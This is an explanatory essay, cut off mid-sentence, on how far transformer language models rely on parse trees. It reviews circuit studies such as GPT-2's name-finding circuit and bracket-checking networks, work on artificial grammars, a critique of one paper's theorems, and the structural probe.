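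In large models, they suggest, induction heads may also match tokens that are merely similar to the current one. If tokens can count as similar because they have the same grammatical role, grammar could come back in through the matching step. Copying can also help with hierarchical input. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of three models on artificial hierarchical sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely hurt the largest, while disabling equally many other heads made little difference. (Whether hierarchical training data cause induction heads to form is a separate question.)

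### Finding the right name

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In grammatical terms, the answer is the person who is not the subject of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gets this right. They found a method based on repetition: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The heads divide up the work as follows:

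- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, attend to the word after it. Both signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
- At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
- Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them. The signal from the S-inhibition heads turns their attention away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

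Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Eight more are backups that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, so performance fell by only 5%.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Most matter at only one place in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average and measured the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". In the full model, the average gap corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The circuit preserved 87% of the gap. In a harder test, they searched for heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found that the circuit was incomplete.

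The best evidence that GPT-2 relies on repetition comes from adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. John is still the subject of "gave", so a method based on grammatical roles would give the same answer. But both names now occur twice, and the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" in 0.4% of cases. The circuit does not fully explain why the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time when both names were repeated.

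This is good evidence about how GPT-2 chooses between the two names, but much weaker evidence that grammar plays no part in how it processes the sentence, because the experiment was designed to hold grammar constant. Wang and colleagues computed the averages separately for each sentence template so that the disabled heads would still supply their usual grammatical information. Their score also compares only "Mary" with "John", so it leaves out how the model determines that a name is likely after "gave a drink to". They did not trace the MLPs, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. One of the backup heads also seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

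### Checking brackets by counting

Researchers at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of Wang's team worked, also analysed a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and is right 99.99% of the time on random strings.

The simplest way to check brackets is a running count that goes up by one at each "(" and down by one at each ")". As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sets out, a string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string "(()())" passes:

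| Bracket | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of "(" from here to the end | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |

The string "())(()" has equal numbers of both brackets but fails, because its count drops to −1 at the third.

The Redwood network uses the shares in the bottom row. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends evenly to many tokens computes an average rather than a total. One first-layer head attends about evenly to all the brackets further right, which gives roughly the share that are opening brackets. A string is balanced if this share is exactly one half at the first bracket and never more than one half anywhere. The MLPs turn the shares into yes-or-no results, and later-layer heads collect them. The network separately checks that the first bracket is an opening one.

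To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on another string that gave the same result on the relevant check. If the head computes only that check, the swap should not hurt performance. On a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled answers and 100% is the loss of the intact network, the broad account scored 93%. The most detailed version scored 72%, but that overstates its success, because its loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 that would result from giving every string the same probability. So the researchers have the outline of the algorithm but not all of its details.

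The LessWrong reply describes bracket-checking as a task without inherent tree structure. That is a mistake, because a very small context-free grammar generates all the balanced strings:

- S → ( S ) S
- S → nothing

This grammar gives every balanced string a tree. In "(()())", an outer pair contains two smaller pairs side by side. The network never matches each opening bracket with its closing bracket, so it doesn't build this tree. The example shows that a transformer can handle a tree-like language almost perfectly without building trees, so it is better evidence for the commenter's view than the reply suggests.

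This network also shows how a probe could mislead. The running count determines the whole tree, because an opening bracket's partner is the first later bracket that returns the count to its value before the opening bracket. A good enough probe could probably recover the full tree from the shares and positions in the network, even though no step of the computation uses the tree.

### Why several kinds of bracket are harder

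Counting works when all the brackets are the same type. With round and square brackets, "([)]" should fail, but counting each type separately doesn't detect the error. The round count goes 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count goes 0, 1, 1, 0, so both pass. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) treats the strings that pass these separate checks as a separate language, called Shuffle-Dyck.

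To reject "([)]", a checker has to store the order in which the brackets opened. The standard method, which *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes, is a stack. The checker puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the one on top. Ten open brackets of two kinds can come in 1,024 orders, but counting each kind separately distinguishes only 11 cases, from no round brackets to ten. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) gives the general result that, with two or more kinds, the number of cases to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the string, which is too fast for any fixed set of counters.

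This matters for language because every context-free language can be built by combining brackets of several kinds with simple patterns and renaming the symbols. Brackets of only one kind are an unusually easy case.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that, for any fixed maximum depth of nesting, brackets can be checked by counting the openings and closings of each kind at each depth. In "([)]", the round bracket closes at depth two, where only a square bracket has opened, so the counts at that depth don't match. People rarely nest more than a few levels deep, so this could be enough for most text. But a network that tracks the kind of bracket at every depth already has much of the information a stack would hold, so it is harder to say that it works without a tree.

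Language models trained on code seem to use averages too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python with nearly all the weights set to zero, which makes circuits easier to trace. In one model, a head averages a signal for "[" over the preceding text, and a later head promotes "]]" instead of "]" if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, an error that a stack would avoid. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

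Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a less orderly mechanism in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, which had to close nested function calls such as "print(str(str(123". Many heads and neurons each promoted some number of closing brackets, and most were reliable for only one number. One head in CodeLlama-7B was right almost every time, more often than the full model. It attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open. This could be part of a stack, but none of the brackets in these prompts had closed yet, so a head that simply found the first function name would behave the same way.

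### Circuits in larger models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a much wider range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million features, most of which are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. To check the main links, they suppressed or added features in the real model.

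| Task | What they traced | Role of phrase structure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "Dallas" leads to Texas; Texas and "capital" lead to Austin | Possible: the steps follow the nesting of the phrase |
| Rhyme with "grab it" | "Rabbit" is active before the line begins and influences the words leading up to it | None in choosing the rhyme; the sentence then has to fit it |
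| Give the opposite of "small" in three languages | Features for "opposite", "small" and the language combine | Unclear |
| Add 36 and 59 | A rough total and the last digit, in parallel | None visible |
| Evaluate (4 + 5) * 3 | 4 + 5 gives 9, which then serves as an intermediate result | Likely: the brackets determine the grouping |
| Suggest a question for a pregnant patient | Symptoms lead to a diagnosis, which leads to further symptoms | None visible |
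| Name Michael Jordan's sport | A familiar name suppresses a default "can't answer" response | None visible |

In the Dallas example, the model works partly as a tree-structured network would. "The state containing Dallas" is a phrase inside a larger phrase, and the model works out the inner one first. It also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which skips the inner phrase. The experiments do not show whether the grammar guides the two steps or whether "Dallas", "state" and "capital" would lead to "Austin" in any arrangement. A better test would compare phrases such as "the king's sister's doctor" and "the king's doctor's sister", which contain the same words but nest them differently.

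The method also can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another, because it treats the original model's attention patterns as fixed. If a model uses a parse, choosing where to attend is one of the most likely places for it to matter, for example when a head at a verb has to find the subject. Lindsey and colleagues found that a crucial link in the "opposite of small" circuit seems to work by changing attention, which their graphs cannot show. The "none visible" entries in the table are therefore weak evidence that phrase structure is absent.

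Researchers do find grammatical features when they trace a task that depends on grammar. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that are ambiguous halfway through. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed, so a comma could come next, or it may be the subject of a new clause, so "was" could come next. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they found features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. When they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and moved the end of the clause to "signed", the model's preference switched from the comma to "was". Changing random features had no effect.

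Subjects, objects and clause boundaries are the parts of a tree that distinguish the two readings, though they don't make up a complete tree. Features representing them were a minority of the circuit. Most features detected single words, and some had no clear connection to either reading. Hanna and Mueller also asked the larger Gemma 2 2B questions about completed sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The model answered most of them correctly but hardly used the earlier grammatical features. At least in this case, grammatical features mattered much more for predicting the next word than for answering a question about the sentence.

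### Why a list of circuits is not a sample

The commenter's examples show that transformers have other ways to do tasks that seem to need a parse, but they can't show how common this is. Researchers chose these behaviours partly because they were easy to trace. Wang and colleagues picked their task because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the same task because it has "the right shape", with a one-token answer that is easy to score. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks by hand and fully interpreted three circuits "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and call their published cases a biased sample.

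This kind of selection could hide a lot of tree structure. Suppose that trees matter in 300 of 1,000 behaviours, and that researchers trace half of the other 700 but only 5% of the 300, because building a tree takes many components over several layers. Only 15 of their 365 published circuits would involve trees, which is 4%, although the true share is 30%. Even without this bias, three examples are very few. If trees mattered in half of all behaviours, there would be a one in eight chance that three behaviours picked at random included none that involve trees.

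Selection can also work in the other direction, since researchers who set out to study grammar find circuits for it, such as the one for subject-verb agreement in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025). A list of circuits therefore depends heavily on what researchers looked for.

Descriptions of circuits can also leave out grammar. Lindsey and colleagues say that a large fraction of the active features on a typical prompt are "boring", such as those that raise the probability of any number in an arithmetic problem, and they concentrate on the features that determine which number. By the same logic, a feature that raises the probability of any noun after "the" would probably count as boring. They attribute one run of words to "simple induction, copying, and grammar-based behavior" without tracing the grammar further. Automatic labelling could make this worse. *LLMs Can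 Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs its labelling model to avoid jargon such as "noun phrase" and "syntactic". That makes the labels easier to read, but anyone who searched them for phrase structure would find too little.

A fairer estimate would start from the whole model instead of a chosen behaviour. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. They examine three attention behaviours in detail: one concerning the previous token, one called "previous syntax boundary movement", and one involving a detector for "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The last two involve grammar, though neither obviously needs a tree. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose which behaviours to examine, but their method lists all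 the pieces, so researchers could sample them at random and count how many respond to phrase structure.

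## Models trained on artificial grammars

Nobody knows every regularity in English text, so it is hard to say how much of a language model's computation could be explained by trees. With artificial data, the researcher writes the grammar and knows the correct tree for every string. Experiments on such data can show whether a transformer learns trees when they help with its training task, and how it uses them, but not how much they help with ordinary text.

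### Strings that are hard to parse

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on strings from seven context-free grammars they designed. The five hardest grammars have a root symbol, then five levels with three phrase symbols each, and three tokens at the bottom. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string can have up to 729 tokens, and the median in the hardest grammar is 247. Because there are only three distinct tokens, the same short sequence can belong to many different phrases, and identifying the right one may depend on tokens hundreds of places away.

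English is much easier in this respect. An adverb followed by an adjective, for example, nearly settles what kind of phrase they form. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2-style network with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a context-free grammar derived from hand-parsed English, so they considered English too easy for their purpose. Their finding also bears on the fraction that trees explain. GPT-2 small is hundreds of times larger than that network and current models are far larger still, so the bare grammar of English may need only a tiny share of a model's capacity. (A real model also has to work out the grammatical class of each word and use meaning to choose between possible trees, which takes more.)

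The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming. Here are four rules from one of the grammars, with letters in place of the original numbers:

- T → P Q
- P → a b a
- Q → c b
- R → a b

The string "a b a c b" is a T. After the first two tokens, a parser that works from left to right can't tell whether an R has just ended or a P is still under way. It could try every possible tree, but the number of trees grows exponentially with the length of the string. Dynamic programming instead works out which symbols could produce each stretch of the string, starting with the shortest stretches, and stores every result for later use:

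| Stretch | Tokens | Possible symbol | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a b | R | R → a b |
| 4–5 | c b | Q | Q → c b |
| 1–3 | a b a | P | P → a b a |
| 1–5 | a b a c b | T | P covers 1–3 and Q covers 4–5 |

If $\mathrm{DP}(i,j,X)$ is 1 when the symbol $X$ can produce tokens $i+1$ to $j$, the last row is

$$\mathrm{DP}(0,5,T) = \mathrm{DP}(0,3,P) \cdot \mathrm{DP}(3,5,Q) = 1 \cdot 1$$

The R in the first row is a correct entry, but no rule combines it with the rest of the string, so it is not part of the final tree. A computer can easily check the roughly 31,000 stretches in a 250-token string. To predict the next token, a model must also compute which symbols can follow the text so far, which takes a second table of the same kind.

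The networks learned these languages very well. On the hardest grammar, the two versions with modern ways of encoding token positions had only about 0.0005 more prediction loss per token than a perfect model (their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token probabilities). This grammar has roughly one bit of real uncertainty per token, so the extra loss was under 0.1% of the perfect model's loss. With GPT-2's original position encoding, the extra loss was about eight to ten times larger.

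### How the networks store the parse

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear probe to name the phrase symbol above each token at every level of the tree. Its accuracy on the hardest grammar, in per cent, was:

| Network | Level 6 (just above the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (just below the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, modern (rotary) positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
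| GPT, fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT, untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network scores well above zero because the probe can learn some of the grammar by itself. Training on next-token prediction raises the score much further, especially in the middle of the tree, even though the training data doesn't mark the phrases.

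The probe needs only the hidden state at a phrase's last token, or at the tokens next to it, to find the phrase's symbol. In the example, the hidden state at the third token would encode that a P has just ended. A left-to-right dynamic-programming parser could store this information in the same place.

The attention weights also fit this account. They depend mostly on the distance between two tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight at each distance. The remaining attention tends to go from the end of one phrase to the end of the nearest earlier one. In the example, a head at the fifth token would attend to the third, which is necessary to combine P and Q into T. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, but they do not specify which version, because the same table can be filled in exponentially many ways.

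The second row of the table weakens the argument from attention. In this network, each head always takes a plain average over a fixed number of preceding tokens, so no head can selectively attend to the end of a phrase. The probe still recovered the tree about as well as it did from the network with normal attention. The fixed-attention network also predicted the hardest language better than the original GPT-2 design did, though not as well as the modern designs. Attending to phrase ends therefore seems to help with prediction, but a network can encode the tree without it. Disabling the heads that link phrase ends would test more directly whether a network with normal attention uses those links to parse.

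DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in masked tokens, failed to represent the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so surrounding tokens are usually enough to fill a gap, so the network rarely needs to work out the rest of the tree. BERT may therefore represent less of the tree than a next-word model does, which is a reason for caution about the many studies of syntax that used it. Training on masked tokens does not rule out good parsing, however. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) report evidence that encoders trained to fill in masks can approximate exact inference on tree-generated sequences. Their networks learned the levels of the tree one after another, starting with the correlations between nearby tokens.

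Errors also disrupted the parsing easily. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced 15% of the tokens at the start of a string, networks trained on error-free data completed it correctly only about 30% of the time. Including errors in as little as a tenth of the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error. Ordinary text contains many errors, so training on it probably gives language models the same benefit.

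These experiments show that a transformer can learn to parse long, difficult strings just by predicting the next token. But the grammar was the only thing in the data to learn, whereas ordinary text also contains idioms, names and facts.

### Two rules for forming a question

When a rule about word order would do just as well, a network may have no reason to learn the tree. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, studied such cases with small transformers that they trained from scratch. One task was to turn statements into questions. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Here "does" is both the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and the one that belongs to the main verb, so there are two possible rules. They give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

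- Moving the first auxiliary (the linear rule) gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"
- Moving the main verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

The training data had 50,000 question pairs that fitted both rules. Another 50,000 examples had the network copy a statement, and only these included sentences like the last one. The test used 10,000 sentences for which the two rules give different questions. A network scores 0% if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule.

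Earlier studies had found that transformers fail this kind of test. Murty and colleagues (2023) traced part of the failure to ending training too soon. The networks handled familiar sentence types perfectly early in training, but their accuracy on new structures kept rising long afterwards. On datasets where earlier studies had reported less than 20% accuracy, longer training raised the average to 80%.

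Ahuja and colleagues found that the training objective matters too. They compared five:

- predicting every word of the statement and the question (language modelling)
- reading the statement with one network and writing the question with another
- predicting only the words of the question, with a single network
- choosing the right auxiliary from a list
- filling in blanks where an auxiliary might go

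The study tested five training objectives on English and German questions, passives, verb tense and subject-verb agreement, leaving out pairings of objective and task that made no sense. All five objectives gave nearly perfect results on familiar sentence types, but only language modelling gave consistently high accuracy on new structures in every task. On English questions, its accuracy on new structures averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%.

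The comparison with the third objective is the most informative, because both objectives use a single network that predicts words from left to right and differ in whether errors on the original statement count towards the loss. With English questions, leaving the statement out of the loss reduced accuracy to 60% or less at every network size. With German questions and passives, some network sizes did equally well when the statement was left out. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule for English questions when it was trained to predict every word, but not when it was trained to produce only the question, so the advantage of predicting every word does not depend on the transformer's design.

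Ahuja and colleagues suggest that hierarchical rules are a simpler description of the full sentences, even if a linear rule is simpler for the auxiliary alone. They tested this on subject-verb agreement, where the linear rule is that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. They wrote grammars by hand and compared how probable each one was given the training data:

$$\log p(\text{grammar} \mid \text{data}) = \log p(\text{data} \mid \text{grammar}) + \log p(\text{grammar}) + \text{constant}$$

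The first term on the right measures fit. The second measures simplicity, because grammars with more symbols and rules get a lower probability. Totals closer to zero are better:

| Data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 sentence types | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| | Any word class may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |
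| 12 sentence types | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| | Any word class may follow any other | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The hierarchical grammar is best for varied data because it fits almost as well with far fewer rules, but the grammar that ignores word order altogether is best when there are only 12 sentence types. The transformers' behaviour matched this. On sentences where the two rules disagree, a network trained on 120 types chose the main verb's form correctly nearly every time, while one trained on 12 types was right about half the time and so preferred neither rule.

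Two datasets are very little evidence for a general link between simplicity and what transformers learn. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they do not claim that the networks contain anything like these grammars. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to real language models because ordinary text is far more varied than 120 sentence types.

For measuring a fraction, Ahuja and colleagues' most useful experiment was on a question-forming network that was partway through training and got 30% of the new structures right. Without changing any weights, they searched for subsets of its 48 attention heads that followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear one. They found one subset that got 100% of the new structures right, and another that got 0% but still handled familiar sentence types perfectly, so it followed the linear rule. The same search found neither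 in untrained networks. Both subsets remained at the end of training, when the network as a whole had moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the training data included 10,000 extra examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the search found no linear subset.

A model can behave as if it follows a sentence's tree structure even though some of its attention heads could carry out a rule that doesn't need the tree. Testing only the model's behaviour would miss these heads and overstate how much of its computation the tree explains.

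### Three mechanisms with one proposed cause

So far, the hierarchy in the data has been a hierarchy of phrases. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue more broadly that hierarchy in the data explains three mechanisms with no obvious connection to parsing. These are function vectors, the Hydra effect, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by copying.

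A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several solved examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten attention heads did most to convey what the task was. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, summed the averages, and added the resulting vector to a hidden state while the model read a prompt with no examples. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only words the models got right when given ten examples.

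In the Hydra effect, later layers of a model partly compensate for a layer that has been disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's highest-scoring answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The backup heads in GPT-2's name-finding circuit also show this effect.

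Rohweder and colleagues start from a model of how text arises. Suppose a website publishes crime reports and recipes. The type of article is a global hidden cause, $Z^{(0)}$. Each paragraph has a local hidden cause, $Z^{(1)}$, such as a witness's account or a police search, which depends on the type of article. The words depend on both:

$$p(X, Z^{(0)}, Z^{(1)}) = p(Z^{(0)})\; p(Z^{(1)} \mid Z^{(0)}) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid Z^{(1)}_t, Z^{(0)})$$

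The first group of assumptions is reasonable for ordinary text, apart from a technical condition on the probabilities. The assumptions are that some words depend on both a global and a local cause, that the earlier text gives information about both, and that at least two separate stretches of text give information about the global cause through different local causes. These local causes must be independent once the global cause is known.

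The best possible prediction of the next word averages over the possible global causes, weighting each by its probability given the text so far. Several separate stretches of text affect that probability, so according to Theorem 1, a model that minimises prediction loss must combine information from all of them. Rohweder and colleagues identify this with two known mechanisms: induction heads, which fetch information from earlier text, and a function vector, which could hold the model's estimate of the global cause. The theorem doesn't require either mechanism. For example, a model could recognise a crime report by counting words like "police" and "burglary", without matching any repeated sequence.

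**Theorem 2.** This theorem describes how to combine the information. If $e_i(c)$ is the log probability of stretch $i$ given the global cause $c$, then

$$\log P(c \mid \text{text}) = \log P(c) + e_1(c) + e_2(c) + \dots + e_m(c) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every $c$.

Suppose that crime reports and recipes are equally common, and that each of two paragraphs is four times as likely to appear in a crime report as in a recipe. The odds that the text is a crime report are then 16 to 1, with each paragraph adding two bits to the log odds. This is Bayes' rule for independent evidence, and the theorem is correct.

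The next step in the argument is that training produces a separate specialised component for each stretch of evidence. This step assumes that the gradients for different stretches (the directions in which training changes the weights) are nearly perpendicular. Theorem 3 concerns the Fisher matrix, $F = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$, which measures how sensitive the model's estimate is to changes in its weights. Here $u$ is the sum of the gradients $u_i$ for the separate stretches. The claimed result is that $F$ is approximately a sum of separate matrices, one per stretch, so learning from one stretch hardly disturbs what the model has learned from another.

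The proof contains an error. It shows that the inner products $u_i^\top u_j$ are small and concludes that the matrices $u_i u_j^\top$ are small, which does not follow. Take the perpendicular gradients $u_1 = (1,0)$ and $u_2 = (0,1)$. The theorem would make $F$ equal to the sum of the two separate matrices, but in fact

$$uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{whereas} \quad u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

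The result would hold if the gradients also varied independently around zero, but that is a different assumption.

**Theorem 4.** The last theorem is about the Hydra effect. Let $\mu_1$ be the output of one specialised component and $\nu$ the sum of all the others, and let $\phi$ turn their total into a score for the correct next word. Rohweder and colleagues assume that $\phi$ has diminishing returns in the direction of $\mu_1$. They conclude that removing the component does not lower the score on average:

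$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\nu)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\phi(\nu + \mu_1)]$$

The proof approximates the effect of $\mu_1$ by a linear term and a curvature term. Diminishing returns make the curvature term negative or zero. The linear term would normally be positive, because a useful component raises the score of the correct word. The proof removes this term using the claim that $\mu_1$ averages roughly zero given the global cause and the other components' outputs. This claim is not one of the listed assumptions, and it is hard to reconcile with what the component does. A component that detects crime reports should have a different average output for crime reports than for recipes, so it can't average zero for both. If $\mu_1$ did average zero, it would just be noise, and removing it wouldn't hurt.

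The theorem's conclusion is also stronger than the effect it should explain. It would mean that disabling a layer does no harm on average, but McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so some harm remained.

### Hierarchical and flat data compared

The experiments don't depend on these proofs. In the first, Rohweder and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments. Each sequence has one of four global causes, and each segment has one of 16 local causes. A segment consists of six tokens that depend on the local cause, a fixed cue, and a final token that depends on both causes. In the "flat" version, the final token depends only on the local cause, with probabilities averaged over the global causes. Ten pairs of networks, one of each pair trained on each kind of data, gave the following results:

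- Induction heads and function vectors developed in the networks with hierarchical data, while the scores in the flat networks stayed near zero.
- The Hydra effect also appeared mainly with hierarchical data when the researchers disabled single heads. When they disabled entire layers, the difference was weaker and did not survive correction for the number of tests.
- The differences in the first three measures were large, between 1.8 and 4.5 standard deviations of the difference within pairs, with $p < 0.001$.

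These figures don't isolate the effect of hierarchy. To measure function vectors, the researchers take attention output from the earlier segments and add it while the network reads the last segment alone. In flat data, the earlier segments contain no information about the last token, so the score was almost bound to be near zero. The experiment shows that networks learn to use distant information when it helps. Showing that hierarchy is the cause would require a control with useful distant information but without two levels of hidden causes, such as data in which segments repeat tokens from earlier ones.

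Rohweder and colleagues also checked the assumptions behind Theorems 3 and 4 in these networks. They found diminishing returns on average with both kinds of data. The assumption about gradients is that every pair is nearly perpendicular, but they reported only the smallest similarity between any two heads. With 48 heads there are 1,128 pairs, so at least one is likely to be nearly perpendicular even if most are not.

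The second experiment used larger networks, and its data more closely resembled ordinary text. Each of its two networks had 17 million parameters and 16 layers, and learned from about 10 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 1,000. The first learned from n-gram data, where each token's probabilities depend only on the few tokens before it. The second learned from a probabilistic context-sensitive grammar (PCSG). This grammar divides documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences. Each sentence either has a subject, verb and object or joins simpler sentences with connectors. The grammar is context-sensitive because every document has its own set of frequent words. For comparison, the experiment also used versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text, that were saved during training.

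| | N-gram data | PCSG data | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | None | Sharp rise at about 6,000 training steps | Present, with a similar rise |
| Function vectors | Not shown, as the network did not learn from examples in its context | Strong increase after about 6,000 steps | Not measured, to save computation |
| Hydra effect | None | Present, stronger than in OLMo-1B | Present |

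The PCSG network also learned the trees. A probe recovered about 90% of the links in the correct trees from layers 5 to 10. By about 4,000 training steps, the network had mostly learned which tokens could come next, and it learned the deeper structure later.

The two artificial datasets differ in more than hierarchy, although Rohweder and colleagues consider it the only difference. In the n-gram data, text further back than the last few tokens never helps with prediction, because the same probabilities apply throughout. In the PCSG data, a word that has been frequent in the document so far is likely to occur again, so copying is useful even for a network that ignores sentence structure. Two further datasets could test which difference matters. One would keep the sentence grammar but give all documents the same frequent words, and the other would keep the document-specific words but put them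 in random order. If induction heads developed only with the second dataset, the nested sentences would not be the cause.

The measure of the Hydra effect is similarly ambiguous. The researchers disabled a layer and looked for a rise in the correct token's score at the next layer. Another component may have taken over, or the disabled layer may have been lowering the score. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, including OLMo, even when no layer is disabled. The next layer also adjusts how much it cancels to the strength of the previous layer's output. Some of what looks like a backup for a disabled layer could therefore occur because the next layer no longer has that layer's output to cancel.

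### A shared topic is not a parse tree

The LessWrong commenter's best example of a mechanism with no tree in it was the induction head, which copies without regard to phrases. If Rohweder and colleagues are right about the cause, models could still learn induction heads because of hierarchy in the training data, such as documents having topics. That would explain why the heads develop, but it wouldn't change what they compute, which is only copying.

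The hierarchy in the two-level model is also much simpler than a linguist's tree. It has a topic at the top, segments below it and words at the bottom, with no phrases inside other phrases of the same kind. The sum in Theorem 2 stays the same if the segments change places, so a model could infer the topic without knowing their order. A parse depends on order, which is why "the dog bit Anna" and "Anna bit the dog" differ. Even the PCSG has little phrase structure in the linguist's sense, since every subject and object is a single token. So the claim covers more of a language model than a claim about parse trees would, partly because it uses "hierarchical" more broadly.

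The two senses conflict in one respect. By the tree projection measure that Murty and colleagues used in 2022, a transformer is more tree-like the less a phrase's vector depends on the rest of the sentence. A global cause, such as the topic, matters because it carries information from one part of the text to another. If a model uses the topic to interpret "bank" in "the old bank", the phrase's vector will depend more on its surroundings. Rohweder and colleagues would count this as an effect of hierarchy, but by Murty and colleagues' measure the phrase would fit a tree-structured network less well.

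## Reading parse trees from hidden states

Researchers who design an artificial grammar know the correct tree for every string. For English, researchers rely on treebanks, which are collections of sentences with trees that linguists drew or checked by hand. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a treebank of newspaper articles to test whether BERT's hidden states contain dependency trees. Their method, the structural probe, became the standard tool for such tests, and much of the evidence about trees in ordinary language models depends on it or a similar method.

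### From distances to a tree

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The child ate red apples", "The" is one link from "child", two from "ate", three from "apples" and four from "red". Given the distances between all pairs of words, we can rebuild the tree by joining every pair at distance one.

Hewitt and Manning looked for the same distances between hidden states. A hidden state contains a great deal besides syntax, so they first multiplied each one by a matrix $B$, which picks out some directions and rescales them. Their hypothesis was that some $B$ makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links $d(i,j)$:

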